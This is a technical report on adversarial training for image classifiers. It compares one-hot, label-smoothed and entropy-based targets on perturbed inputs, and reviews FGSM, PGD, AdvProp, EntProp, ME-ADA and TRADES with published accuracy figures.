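# Adversarial training with confident or uncertain targets

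## Perturbed inputs, targets and confidence

Adversarial training is a method for making machine-learning classifiers harder to fool. An algorithm changes each training input slightly, in a direction that raises the classifier's error, and the classifier trains on the result. The method addresses a weakness of neural networks, which can misidentify the object in a photograph, often with near certainty, after a change too small for a person to notice. Researchers call such an input an adversarial example. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) changed the pixels of a panda photograph by about the smallest amount that an 8-bit image can record, and a network that had labelled the picture a panda then labelled it a gibbon.

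Anyone who trains on such inputs has to decide which answer the model should learn to give. The altered panda still looks like a panda, so the obvious choice is the original label with full certainty. A trainer could also ask for the original label with less certainty, or for no definite answer at all. The sensible choice depends partly on how much the input has changed, since a large enough change can leave a picture that no longer looks like anything.

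### From scores to a loss

A classifier for K classes ends in K numbers, one per class, called logits. The softmax function turns them into probabilities:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Here zₖ is the logit of class k. The model outputs a list of probabilities p. Its prediction is the class with the highest probability, and its confidence is that probability, which can be high even when the prediction is wrong.

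Training compares the output with a target q, which is also a list of probabilities over the classes. A confident or one-hot target puts probability 1 on the true class and 0 on the rest. The mismatch is usually measured by the cross-entropy, −Σ qₖ log pₖ. For a one-hot target, this reduces to minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives the true class, which is about 0.7 when that probability is 0.5, 4.6 when it is 0.01, and zero only when it is 1. Softmax never gives a probability of exactly 1 with finite logits, so widening the gap between the true class's logit and the others always lowers the loss. Christian Szegedy and colleagues, who introduced label smoothing in *Rethinking the Inception Architecture for Computer Vision* (2015), warned that the model may overfit as a result and may become too confident in its predictions to adapt.

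Entropy, −Σ pₖ log pₖ, does not depend on a target. It measures how widely the output spreads its probability across the K classes, from 0 for a one-hot output to log K for a uniform one.

The derivative of the cross-entropy with respect to each logit has a very simple form. Because log pₖ equals zₖ − log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ), the cross-entropy equals log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ) − Σ qₖzₖ, and differentiating gives

pₖ − qₖ

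or output minus target. Gradient descent moves against the derivative, so it pushes a logit up where the output falls short of the target and down where the output exceeds it. The push on any one logit never exceeds 1 in size.

### Moving the input

Training differentiates the loss with respect to the model's weights. An attacker differentiates it with respect to the input and leaves the weights alone. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) of Goodfellow and colleagues does this once:

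x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL)

L is the cross-entropy with the true label. The sign function keeps only the sign of each pixel's derivative, so every pixel with a non-zero derivative moves up or down by exactly ε. They argue that such small changes have a large effect because networks behave almost linearly and images have many pixels. If a linear unit has n weights of average size m, the attack shifts its value by εmn, which grows with the number of pixels even if ε stays the same. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, they let each pixel move by 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. A network without adversarial training misclassified 89.4% of the resulting images, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

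One step along a straight line can miss the worst input nearby, and in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) there is a reminder that FGSM's purpose was speed and not the smallest possible perturbation. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the standard attack for training, in the form

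xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL))

The gradient is evaluated at xₜ. The projection Π moves any pixel that differs from its original value by more than ε back to the edge of the permitted range. Each run started from a random point inside that range.

PGD therefore has a step size α, which sets how far each step goes, and a separate perturbation budget ε, which limits how far the final input can be from the original. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, Mądry and colleagues trained with seven steps of size 2 and a budget of 8, with pixel values running from 0 to 255. Seven steps in one direction would change a pixel by 14, but the projection limits the change to 8. FGSM takes only one step, so α and ε are equal. Some one-step methods use the raw gradient instead of its sign, a variant that *Adversarial Examples* (2017) lists as the Fast Gradient Value method. This variant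 does not limit the change to each pixel, so the same step size can move the input a very different distance.

These attacks are also used to measure robustness. Clean accuracy is the share of unperturbed test inputs that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it still classifies correctly after an attack, and the figure means little unless the attack and its budget are stated. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues had a clean accuracy of 87.3%. With the same budget of 8 for every attack, its robust accuracy was 56.1% against FGSM, 50.0% against seven-step PGD and 45.8% against twenty-step PGD. An attack can fail even when an adversarial example exists within the budget, so measured robust accuracy is only an upper bound on the true value, and it can be far too high if the attack is weak.

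### Direction and target are separate choices

The word "adversarial" describes how the input moves. It settles nothing about what the trainer should ask of the model afterwards, although the standard method makes the two look like one decision. Mądry and colleagues write adversarial training as a contest over a single loss:

minimise over the weights: the average of max L(x + δ, y), with the maximum over all permitted changes δ

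The attacker changes the input to raise the cross-entropy with the true label y, and the trainer lowers that cross-entropy using the same label. Nobody checks that y still fits the new input. Goodfellow and colleagues acknowledged this, describing the procedure as using a "heuristic labeler" that copies the label from a nearby point. This heuristic is safe when a person cannot see the change.

*Adversarial Unlearning* (Setlur, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2022) also moves the input to increase the same loss, but moves it much further and trains the model to make high-entropy predictions there instead of predicting the original label. Ordinary label smoothing leaves the input unchanged and softens only the label. When one of these methods beats another, the cause may be the target, the movement or the distance, and a comparison that changes all three at once cannot isolate the cause.

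Mądry and colleagues' justification for adversarial training requires the attacker and the trainer to use the same loss. They train at the worst input they can find, relying on Danskin's theorem, which says that, for smooth losses, the gradient at the inner maximum gives a direction that reduces the worst-case loss. They acknowledge that their networks do not strictly meet the theorem's conditions, but report that the loss fell steadily in their experiments. If the attacker and the trainer use different losses, the perturbed input is no longer the worst case for the loss that the trainer is reducing, so training may still work well but needs another justification. *Rethinking Uncertainty in Deep Learning* (Jin, Fan and colleagues, 2020), which reports that softened outputs help adversarial training, includes the entropy term in the attacker's maximum as well as the trainer's loss in its stated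 objective.

In this report, "target" always means the output the model is trained to produce. The word has a different meaning in the literature on attacks, where a "targeted" attack lowers the loss for a particular wrong class to make the model predict that class.

### Two penalties on confidence

Label smoothing mixes the one-hot target with the uniform distribution, with weights 1−γ and γ. With ten classes and γ = 0.1, the true class gets 0.91 and every other class gets 0.01. Setlur and colleagues instead divide γ among only the wrong classes, which would give the true class 0.90. Entropy maximisation keeps the one-hot target and subtracts λ times the output's entropy from the loss.

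The two methods are close relatives, and the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence makes the relation exact. For two distributions a and b, KL(a‖b) is Σ aₖ log(aₖ/bₖ). It is zero when they agree and positive otherwise, and swapping a and b generally changes its value. Cross-entropy is linear in the target, so the smoothed loss splits into a one-hot part and a uniform part. The uniform part equals KL(uniform‖output) plus log K. For entropy maximisation, KL(output‖uniform) equals log K minus the output's entropy. Hence, with "cross-entropy" standing for the one-hot version:

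label smoothing = (1−γ) · cross-entropy + γ · KL(uniform‖output) + constant

entropy maximisation = cross-entropy + λ · KL(output‖uniform) + constant

Pereyra, Tucker and colleagues (2017), in *Regularizing Neural Networks by Penalizing Confident Output Distributions*, drew this connection under the name "confidence penalty". (Their printed formula for label smoothing has a minus sign before the KL term where it needs a plus; Jin and colleagues give both identities correctly, constants included.)

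The order of the arguments in the KL divergence determines how large each penalty becomes when the output is nearly one-hot. KL(uniform‖output) weights the log-probabilities of all classes equally, so the penalty goes to infinity if any class's probability approaches zero. KL(output‖uniform) weights each log-probability by the class's own probability, so a vanishing class contributes almost nothing and the total never exceeds log K. Meister, Salesky and Cotterell (2020), in *Generalized Entropy Regularization*, prove both facts within a family of penalties that connects the two, where only KL(uniform‖output), the label-smoothing end, diverges.

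The two penalties differ even more in their gradients, which are what change the model in training. With respect to logit k, the gradient of KL(uniform‖output) is pₖ − 1/K, which is output minus target again. The gradient of KL(output‖uniform) is pₖ(log pₖ + H), where H is the output's entropy. This is the entropy gradient that Pereyra and colleagues derive, with its sign reversed. As the output approaches one-hot, this gradient goes to zero for every class, because the factor pₖ shrinks it for the losing classes and both log pₖ and H go to zero for the winning class. The following values are for three classes, with the two losing classes splitting the remaining probability equally.

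| Confidence | KL(uniform‖output) | Its gradient, top logit | KL(output‖uniform) | Its gradient, top logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.26 |
| 0.99 | 2.44 | 0.66 | 1.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.9999 | 5.50 | 0.67 | 1.10 | 0.001 |

This happens because softmax is flat at its extremes. The derivative of a probability with respect to its own logit is p(1−p), and *Softmax is not Enough (for Adaptive Conformal Classification)* (2026) notes that this derivative and the entropy both fall to zero as the top probability nears 1. At 0.99 the derivative is already below 0.01. KL(uniform‖output) avoids the problem because the slope of log p is 1/p, which cancels the small factor p for a class with probability near zero. Entropy multiplies log p by p, which restores the small factor.

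The label-smoothing penalty grows without limit as the gap between the logits widens, but the updates it produces stay moderate. For two classes, *The Implicit Bias of Logit Regularization* (2026) gives the penalty as ½ log(2 + 2 cosh t), where t is the gap. For a large gap, this is close to half the gap, so the slope is nearly constant.

The same contrast appears in reinforcement learning, where a softmax spreads probability over actions instead of classes. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) proves that training converges in polynomial time, and the proof depends on KL(uniform‖output) keeping every probability away from zero. The paper leaves open whether the milder entropy bonus allows a similar guarantee.

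In ordinary training on unperturbed inputs, label smoothing and the confidence penalty have performed more similarly than their formulas might suggest. Pereyra and colleagues measured a CIFAR-10 test error of 6.89% with label smoothing and 6.77% with the confidence penalty. Meister and colleagues tuned the strength of both for German-to-English translation on a small corpus and reached 37.2 and 37.5 respectively on BLEU, a score of overlap with reference translations. In these experiments, the one-hot cross-entropy is applied to the same inputs as the penalty, and its gradient also shrinks as the model becomes sure of the true class, so even a weak penalty can balance it. Jin and colleagues use this balance to match the two methods. With ten classes, a penalty weight of λ = 2 has the same optimal output as a smoothing strength of γ = 0.74, about 0.33 on the true class and 0.07 on each of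 the others. Entropy maximisation on a labelled input therefore also has a softened target, though an implicit one.

That balance is absent when a trainer applies only the entropy term to a perturbed input. The best output is then uniform, but the gradient towards it nearly vanishes when the model is almost certain. This is likely to happen in practice because attacks on undefended networks tend to produce very confident errors, as the MNIST figures show.

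### One perturbed input, three targets

Suppose that there are three classes, that class 1 is true, and that an attack has moved the input until the model's output is (0.2, 0.7, 0.1). The model now predicts class 2. The table gives the logit gradient, output minus target, for each kind of target. Its last column shows the output after one descent step of length 1 applied directly to the logits. (Real training changes the weights, which alter the logits only indirectly.)

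| Target | Probabilities asked for | Logit gradient | Output after the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-hot | (1, 0, 0) | (−0.8, 0.7, 0.1) | (0.50, 0.39, 0.10) |
| Smoothed, γ = 0.3 | (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) | (−0.6, 0.6, 0) | (0.43, 0.45, 0.12) |
| Uniform | (⅓, ⅓, ⅓) | (−0.13, 0.37, −0.23) | (0.27, 0.58, 0.15) |

A negative gradient means that descent raises the logit. All three targets therefore raise the true class's logit, even the uniform target, which carries no information about which class is true. This happens because the model was confident in a wrong class, so any move towards uniformity shifts some probability from that class to the true one. The uniform target also raises the logit of class 3, another wrong class, by more than that of class 1, the true class. The one-hot target raises class 1's logit six times as much as the uniform target does, and lowers class 3's.

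The three targets all raise the true class's probability only while it is below one third. Had the attack failed and left the output at (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), the gradient on the true class would be −0.3 for the one-hot target and −0.1 for the smoothed one, but about +0.37 for the uniform target, which would therefore lower the probability of a correct prediction. Each target stops raising the true class's probability when it reaches the value the target assigns: 1 for the one-hot target, 0.8 for the smoothed one and one third for the uniform one.

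Maximising entropy instead of minimising cross-entropy with a uniform target gives a similar gradient at the original output, about (−0.16, 0.31, −0.15). But at a more extreme error, such as an output of (0.005, 0.99, 0.005), the gradient on the true class is about −0.33 with the uniform target and only −0.03 with the entropy term. The entropy term therefore corrects the worse mistake less strongly than the milder one.

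## The case for the true label at full confidence

In the three-class example, the one-hot target pushed the model towards the true class harder than the other two targets did. Its supporters think this is right because the model has made a plain mistake. A change that nobody can see does not alter what the picture shows, so the label is still correct, and the model should keep predicting it under the worst change an attacker can find.

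### The worst-case objective

Mądry and colleagues expressed this view as the min-max objective described earlier. They begin with an attack model, the exact set of changes a classifier must withstand. Min-max objectives have long been used in robust optimisation, and Mądry and colleagues trace them back to Abraham Wald.

With a one-hot target, the worst-case loss also limits the number of errors. A model that misclassifies an input gives the true class a probability of at most one half, so its cross-entropy there is at least log 2, or about 0.69. The share of inputs that a permitted change can make the model misclassify is therefore at most the average worst-case loss divided by 0.69. If the average is 0.07, that share is at most about 10%, and if the average is zero, so is the share. This guarantee covers only the inputs in the average and the changes in the attack model. It also requires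 the true maximum loss, which PGD only approximates.

The main alternative is the 50/50 mix, which gives equal weight to the loss on the clean input and the loss on its perturbed version. Let L be the clean loss and M the worst-case loss. The two objectives are then

min-max: M = L + (M − L)

50/50 mix: ½L + ½M = L + ½(M − L)

The attack is allowed to leave the input unchanged, so the adversarial loss M is never smaller than the clean loss L. The min-max objective and the mix therefore both include the whole clean loss, but the mix halves the penalty on the extra loss that the attack causes.

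The same split works for errors. *Improving Adversarial Robustness by Putting More Regularizations on Less Robust Samples* (2022) splits the robust error into the natural error, on clean inputs, and the boundary error, which counts inputs that the model classifies correctly until a permitted change flips the prediction. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues had a clean error of 12.7% and an error of 54.2% against twenty-step PGD, so boundary errors made up roughly 41.5 points. Counted in errors, an update that creates one clean error and removes two boundary errors improves the min-max objective but leaves the 50/50 mix unchanged. Min-max training therefore allows updates that the mix would not, and these lower clean accuracy.

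### The price in clean accuracy

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, measured this drawback on ImageNet, a large set of photographs in 1,000 classes. They trained an Inception v3 network on batches of 32 images and replaced some of the images in each batch with adversarial versions. Their attack took one sign step towards the class with the lowest predicted probability. They drew the step size at random for each image, up to 16 on the 0–255 pixel scale, because networks trained at one fixed size became robust only to that size.

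Their loss weighted each adversarial image at 0.3 times a clean one. The second column below shows the resulting share of the loss, assuming they kept this weight in every run. The last column gives accuracy against the same attack at size 16.

| Adversarial images per batch of 32 | Their share of the loss | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 78.2% | 29.7% |
| 4 | 4% | 78.3% | 65.8% |
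| 8 | 9% | 78.1% | 70.5% |
| 16 | 23% | 77.6% | 75.4% |
| 24 | 47% | 77.1% | 76.0% |
| 32 | 100% | 76.3% | 75.8% |

The first four adversarial images in the batch provided most of the robustness without measurably lowering clean accuracy. Going from 16 to 32 lowered clean accuracy by another 1.3 points and raised accuracy under attack by only 0.4 points. Kurakin and colleagues settled on 16, which is half the batch by count but less than a quarter of the loss. The row with 24 is closest to an even split of the loss, and its clean accuracy fell by 1.1 points.

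These losses in clean accuracy are small partly because the training gave little protection. When the attacker took many small steps instead of one, accuracy at size 16 fell to 1.5%, against 0.7% for a network without adversarial training. Kurakin and colleagues also trained on multi-step attacks, without any benefit. Mądry and colleagues did get robustness to such attacks on CIFAR-10. Their clean error was 12.7%, against about 7% for the standard networks of Pereyra and colleagues, which suggests a loss of around six points, although the architectures differ. *Robust Models are less Over-Confident* (Grabinski, Gavrikov and colleagues, 2022) compared 71 published robust models with conventionally trained counterparts and found that the conventional ones could still reach higher clean accuracy.

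The ImageNet experiment is weaker evidence for full confidence than it looks because Inception v3 trains with label smoothing by default, so the targets gave the true label a probability below 1. Switching off label smoothing, dropout (a regulariser that randomly disables units during training) or both lowered clean accuracy by 0.1 to 0.5 points and raised accuracy under attack by 1 to 1.5 points. That would slightly favour confident targets for robustness and softened ones for clean accuracy, but the published ranges pool the two regularisers, so they don't isolate the effect of label smoothing.

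Combining a one-hot target with a simple attack can also cause a problem. When Kurakin and colleagues trained and tested with FGSM, the network scored 87.0% on images perturbed by 16 and only 76.6% on clean ones. FGSM uses the true label to choose its direction, so the perturbation carries information about the label, which the network learns to decode. They called this label leaking, and it disappeared when the attack did not use the true label or took several steps.

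### Why clean accuracy falls

Kurakin and colleagues suggested that adversarial training acts as a regulariser. On a small dataset, where overfitting is the main problem, a regulariser improves test accuracy. On ImageNet, where networks still make many training errors, it raises training error by more than it narrows the gap between training and test error. If this is right, larger networks should lose less accuracy. In their tests, a deeper version of Inception v3 lost 0.6 points and the original lost 0.8. This difference fits the explanation, but the sampling error of a single accuracy on their 50,000 test images is already about 0.2 points. The evidence is worse for the claim about small datasets, because adversarial training lowers accuracy on CIFAR-10, which is small, once the attack is strong.

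In *Towards Understanding the Regularization of Adversarial Robustness on Neural Networks*, Wen, Li and Jia (2020) looked for a cause inside the networks. They trained the same architecture on CIFAR-10 with budgets of 4, 8 and 16 and measured each input's margin, which is the score of the true class minus the highest score of any other class. An input with a margin of zero lies on the decision boundary. As the budget grew, the margins clustered more tightly around zero, robust accuracy rose and clean accuracy fell.

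They explain this through the weight matrices. A matrix stretches its input by different amounts in different directions, and its singular values measure how much. Training with a larger budget made the singular values within most layers more alike, so the network no longer amplified a few directions far more than others. Small perturbations then change the scores less, but so do real differences between classes, such as cat and dog, and some inputs end up just on the wrong side of the boundary.

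This account fits an otherwise odd pattern. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, the test loss tended to fall as the budget grew, even though the test error rose. The networks made more mistakes but were less confident in them, and cross-entropy penalizes confident mistakes most. (On the harder Tiny-ImageNet, the test loss did not fall.) But small margins alone cannot explain the extra errors, because halving every score would halve every margin without changing any prediction. The bunching lowers accuracy only if inputs also move relative to one another. Wen and colleagues observed the smoothing and the errors together, but only conjectured that the network cannot distinguish adversarial changes from real differences between classes.

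A third explanation is that robust training needs more data. According to *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), it discards patterns that predict the label but that a small perturbation can alter. Each image then carries less usable information, so the network needs more of them. The paper cites a theoretical model in which one example is enough to learn a good ordinary classifier, while a robust one needs a number that grows with the square root of the input's dimension. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, whose square root is about 55. This is only a scaling rule for one idealised distribution, but it predicts that more data should reduce the loss in ordinary accuracy. The small loss on ImageNet is consistent with that prediction but is poor evidence for it, because the attack was so weak.

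These experiments don't cleanly test any of the three explanations, because they vary dataset, network size and attack strength together. The explanations are also compatible, since a network that has lost some useful patterns may well have smaller margins.

### Separate statistics for perturbed images

A fourth explanation is batch normalisation, which many image networks use. A batch-normalisation layer subtracts the batch average from each internal signal, divides by the standard deviation and then applies a learned scale and shift. At test time it uses averages saved during training. Clean and adversarial images produce different averages, so a network trained on both saves a mixture that fits neither. In the last row of the ImageNet table, the training batches held no clean images, so the network normalised clean test images with statistics gathered entirely from adversarial ones. Some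 of that 1.9-point loss may come from this mismatch instead of from the target.

AdvProp, a method that Cihang Xie and colleagues published in 2020, removes the mismatch. It passes clean images through the main normalisation layers and adversarial images through an auxiliary set, and uses the same weights for both everywhere else. Both kinds of image keep their true label. At test time the network uses only the main layers, so the auxiliary set adds no computation.

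Enomoto (2024), in *EntProp*, compared AdvProp with several relatives using ResNet-50, a standard image classifier. MixProp sends no adversarial images through the auxiliary layers. It sends MixUp images, each a blend of two pictures with a correspondingly blended label. EntProp, Enomoto's own method, is described below. These are the clean accuracies:

| Dataset | Standard | AdvProp | MixProp | EntProp, most expensive setting |
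|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.13% | 77.10% | 77.20% | 76.47% |
| Cars | 90.18% | 90.45% | 91.30% | 90.21% |
| CIFAR-100 | 79.30% | 78.05% | 81.84% | 80.62% |
| Birds (CUB) | 81.99% | 81.45% | 83.77% | 82.65% |
| Pets | 92.24% | 92.10% | 93.01% | 92.15% |

AdvProp gained about one point on ImageNet and 0.3 on Cars, but lost accuracy on the other three datasets. Enomoto took the ImageNet figure from earlier literature instead of rerunning the method. So confident targets on perturbed images can accompany better clean accuracy, but not reliably. The losses on the small bird and pet datasets also contradict the idea that adversarial training helps most where data are scarce. Enomoto attributes these losses to overfitting in adversarial training.

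AdvProp classified 58.9% of CIFAR-100 images correctly when they were corrupted with artificial blur, noise and weather effects, against 51.0% for standard training. However, it took seven times as much compute to train.

EntProp saves computation by perturbing only some of the images. It first passes a batch through the main layers and calculates the entropy of each output. It then perturbs the images with the highest entropy and trains on them through the auxiliary layers with the true label. The first attack step adds almost no computation, because the pass through the main layers has already produced the gradient it uses. In the full method, the batch consists of MixUp images.

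Enomoto added these parts one at a time to a smaller network on CIFAR-100, perturbing a fifth of the images by a single step of size 1:

- Standard training gave a clean accuracy of 78.45%.
- Sending unperturbed high-entropy images through the auxiliary layers raised it to 79.24%.
- Adding MixUp raised it to 79.66%.
- Adding the adversarial step to both lowered it to 79.41%, while accuracy on corrupted images rose from 54.5% to 55.2%.

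Without MixUp, the adversarial step seems to lower clean accuracy more. The harmonic mean reported for that run implies a clean accuracy of about 78.6%, down from 79.24% before the step. EntProp therefore beats standard training on clean images despite its adversarial examples. The gain came from the auxiliary layers and from MixUp, whose blended labels are not confident targets. MixProp's results support this, since it had the highest clean accuracy on all five datasets without any attack.

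These small perturbations also did not make EntProp robust to attacks. Enomoto reports that every version had an accuracy of about 10% or less against twenty-step PGD, and names this as the method's limitation.

### High entropy in the attack, the true label in the loss

Entropy can also guide the attack itself. Adversarial data augmentation (ADA), which Riccardo Volpi and colleagues introduced in 2018, creates perturbed copies of the training images at intervals, adds them to the dataset with their original labels and continues training. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Maximum-Entropy Adversarial Data Augmentation for Improved Generalization and Robustness*, added an entropy term and called the result ME-ADA. Each step that creates an image is

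x ← x + α · ∇ₓ [cross-entropy + β · entropy − κ · distance]

The distance compares the network's internal features for the new image with those for the image it came from. It replaces the fixed limit on each pixel, so an image can move further if its features stay similar. Zhao and colleagues define the distance as infinite if the label changes, which builds in the confident view's assumption that an image keeps its label however far it moves.

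The entropy term changes which images the attack searches for. Cross-entropy alone is highest where the model puts nearly all its probability on a wrong class. With ten classes and β = 10 (the value for most of their experiments), and ignoring the distance, an output that gives 0.9999 to one wrong class and 0.0001 to the true class scores about 9.2. A uniform output scores 2.3 + 10 × 2.3, or 25.3. The attack therefore searches for images that produce uncertain outputs rather than confident wrong ones.

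ME-ADA looks for inputs where the model is uncertain, then trains the model to remove that uncertainty. The training loss is the cross-entropy with the original one-hot label plus ordinary weight decay (a penalty on large weights), with no reward for entropy. At a uniform output over ten classes, the gradient on the true class's logit is −0.9, which is a strong push towards certainty. RCAD, the method of Setlur and colleagues, is described in similar terms but trains the model towards uncertainty.

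Zhao and colleagues justify the entropy term with information theory. They want images that share as much information as possible with the network's internal representation, and they prove that the entropy of the predicted class over the whole dataset is a lower bound on this shared information. Their algorithm, however, uses the entropy of the output for each image separately, which can be very different. For example, a network that is certain about every image in a balanced ten-class dataset has maximum entropy over the dataset but zero entropy on each image. The average of the individual entropies is never higher than the entropy over the dataset, so the proof motivates the term but doesn't show that it is a good approximation.

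The results are strong on changed images. Zhao and colleagues averaged accuracy over four architectures and fifteen kinds of corruption:

| Training | Corrupted CIFAR-10 | Corrupted CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 71.0% | 44.4% |
| Adversarial training | 72.8% | 44.8% |
| ADA | 75.1% | 48.6% |
| ME-ADA | 80.5% | 52.3% |

ADA and ME-ADA use the same labels and differ only in the entropy term, so this comparison isolates the direction of movement unusually well. In another experiment, the networks trained on 10,000 MNIST digits. On photographs of house numbers, ME-ADA reached 42.0% accuracy, against 35.7% for ADA and 32.0% for standard training. On USPS, whose scanned digits look much like MNIST's, ME-ADA scored 79.1% and standard training 79.9%, so the benefit came with large shifts. Zhao and colleagues do not report accuracy on unchanged test images, so their experiments cannot show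 whether clean accuracy improved. Setlur and colleagues later made that comparison with RCAD.

Kurakin and colleagues had tried a simpler related method in 2016, a one-step attack that only maximised entropy. Compared with no adversarial training, training on this attack lowered clean accuracy on ImageNet from 76.8% to 76.4% and raised accuracy against FGSM at size 16 from 36.7% to 54.8%.

### Why certainty under attack produces less confident models

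Grabinski and colleagues found that adversarially trained models were consistently less overconfident than standard ones, even though a one-hot target assigns a probability of 1 to the true label. They took 71 robust models from RobustBench, a public leaderboard, and trained each architecture again without adversarial training. They defined overconfidence as the average confidence on wrong predictions. The robust models had less of it on both clean and attacked images. Under PGD, the standard models were even more confident when wrong than when right.

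The explanation is that the worst-case loss does not reach zero. Consider a model with two classes whose predictions are fixed, so that training can only multiply its logits by a common factor s. Let the gap between the true logit and the other be +s on the perturbed inputs that it gets right and −s on those that it gets wrong, and let r be the share that it gets wrong. The average loss is

(1 − r) · log(1 + e⁻ˢ) + r · log(1 + eˢ)

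With a one-hot target, setting the derivative to zero gives a confidence of 1 − r. If the attack never succeeds, r is zero and the loss keeps falling as s grows, so the confidence approaches 1. If the attack succeeds on a fifth of the inputs, the best confidence is 0.8, because any higher confidence would add more loss on those inputs than it removes on the rest.

The same factor s also sets the confidence on clean images. Suppose that every attack lowers the gap by 2s. The gap before the attack is then 3s for four fifths of the inputs and s for the rest, so the model classifies every clean input correctly. Its confidence is about 0.98 on the first group and 0.8 on the second, or 0.95 on average, which is too low for a model that makes no errors on clean data.

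Wen and colleagues found results that fit this account. When they increased the perturbation budget but kept the architecture and method fixed, the training loss rose and more test probabilities took intermediate values. However, a network large enough to memorise its perturbed training images can bring the loss back down. This weakens the restraint on confidence and contributes to robust overfitting.

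The leaderboard comparison is less controlled. Its models differ in training data and method, and at least two of the methods, low-temperature distillation and self-adaptive training, use softened labels. Lower confidence also does not always mean better calibration, which is the agreement between a model's confidence and its accuracy. Grabinski and colleagues report mean calibration errors on clean CIFAR-10 images of 0.67 for standard models and 0.19 for robust ones. The 0.67 cannot be an ordinary average gap between confidence and accuracy, because a network that is nearly certain and right more than nine times in ten has a gap of less than 0.1. Their comparison of confidence on wrong predictions is easier to trust. They also found that confidence separated right answers from wrong ones about equally well in both groups on clean images, but that the robust models had a clear advantage under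 PGD, an attack similar to those used in their training.

Low confidence can make a model look robust without itself making it robust. In *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024), rescaling the logits of text classifiers made the classifiers extremely confident or extremely unconfident without changing any predicted class. Adversarial examples still existed, but measured robustness rose in both cases because the attacks' search for them became noisier.

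## The case for the true label at reduced confidence

Adversarial training with one-hot targets lowers a model's confidence only as a side effect. A trainer can also build lower confidence into the target. The original label is still correct, so the model should rank the true class first, but that class's probability can be well below 1 and still be the highest.

A softened target also gives training a stopping point, which a one-hot target lacks. With label smoothing, the loss is lowest when the true logit exceeds each of the others by

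log(1 + K(1−γ)/γ)

which is about 4.5 for ten classes and γ = 0.1. Any larger gap raises the loss again. Supporters hope that this limits overfitting, which is severe in adversarial training.

### Softened targets within adversarial training

Jin and colleagues directly compared one-hot labels, smoothed labels, and one-hot labels with an entropy reward of weight λ = 2 as training targets. They trained ResNet-18 networks with seven PGD steps of size 2 and a budget of 8, and gave clean and perturbed images equal weight in the loss. They averaged the results of three networks per setting.

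Their smoothing was very strong. On CIFAR-10 they used γ = 0.74, the value that matches λ = 2, which gives the true class a target of only 0.334. On CIFAR-100 they used γ = 0.84, which gives the true class a target of only 0.168, though this is still twenty times the target for any wrong class.

The table gives accuracy in percent. PGD and CW are 40-step attacks with a budget of 8. CW, named after Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner, is designed to push the highest wrong logit above the true one instead of raising the cross-entropy.

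| Training | CIFAR-10 clean | PGD | CW | CIFAR-100 clean | PGD | CW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 94.78 | <0.1 | <0.1 | 75.66 | <0.1 | <0.1 |
| Adversarial, one-hot | 86.47 | 43.03 | 43.63 | 59.65 | 19.62 | 19.33 |
| Adversarial, entropy | 87.87 | 45.95 | 44.52 | 62.53 | 26.10 | 22.17 |
| Adversarial, smoothing | 88.31 | 44.79 | 43.75 | 62.83 | 24.05 | 21.02 |
| TRADES | 84.01 | 46.74 | 45.78 | 54.63 | 22.60 | 20.74 |

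One-hot adversarial training lowered clean accuracy by 8.3 points on CIFAR-10 and 16.0 on CIFAR-100 compared with standard training. Smoothing recovered 1.8 and 3.2 of those points, and the entropy reward recovered 1.4 and 2.9, so each method recovered only about a fifth of the loss.

Even that fifth may have come partly from the clean images, which contributed half of the loss and also had softened targets. In standard training, the same smoothing raised clean accuracy by 0.4 points on CIFAR-10 and 1.9 on CIFAR-100. If such effects add up, more than half of the gain on CIFAR-100 could have come from the clean half of the loss. A run that softened only the perturbed images' targets would settle this, but the comparison doesn't include one.

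The gains in robustness depend on the attack. On CIFAR-10, smoothing added 1.8 points under PGD but only 0.1 under CW, and the entropy reward added 2.9 under PGD and 0.9 under CW. The gains were much larger when the attack had twice the training budget, with accuracy under PGD rising from 10.3% to 18.3% with smoothing and to 19.6% with the entropy reward.

TRADES, which Hongyang Zhang and colleagues published in 2019, trains on the true label for clean images and penalises any difference between the outputs for clean and perturbed versions. It was the most robust method on CIFAR-10 at the training budget, but had the lowest clean accuracy on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. When Jin and colleagues added the entropy reward to TRADES, clean accuracy rose by 1.7 points on CIFAR-10 and 6.3 points on CIFAR-100. Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 changed by less than one point in most tests.

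The benefit was much smaller on easier data. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, both softened methods raised clean accuracy by less than 0.1 points. On MNIST, the entropy reward lowered clean accuracy from 98.5% to 98.0%.

The best amount of softening also depended on the network. For the ResNet-18, clean and robust accuracy both rose as λ went from 0.1 to 5, though the results at 2 and 5 were within half a point. At λ = 5, the best output on ten classes gives the true class a probability of only about 0.22. For the larger WideResNet-34-10 on CIFAR-10, Jin and colleagues chose λ = 1 from four candidate values. At that setting, the true class gets a probability of about 0.48. Clean accuracy rose only slightly, from 88.1% to 88.7%, but accuracy under CW rose from 46.2% to 50.4%.

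### How secure the gains are

The main weakness of this comparison is its baseline. Jin and colleagues trained every network to the last epoch (pass through the training data). Robust accuracy on test data tends to peak earlier and then fall, so the one-hot network had probably passed its peak. If softening mainly slows this decline, stopping earlier could give much of the same benefit.

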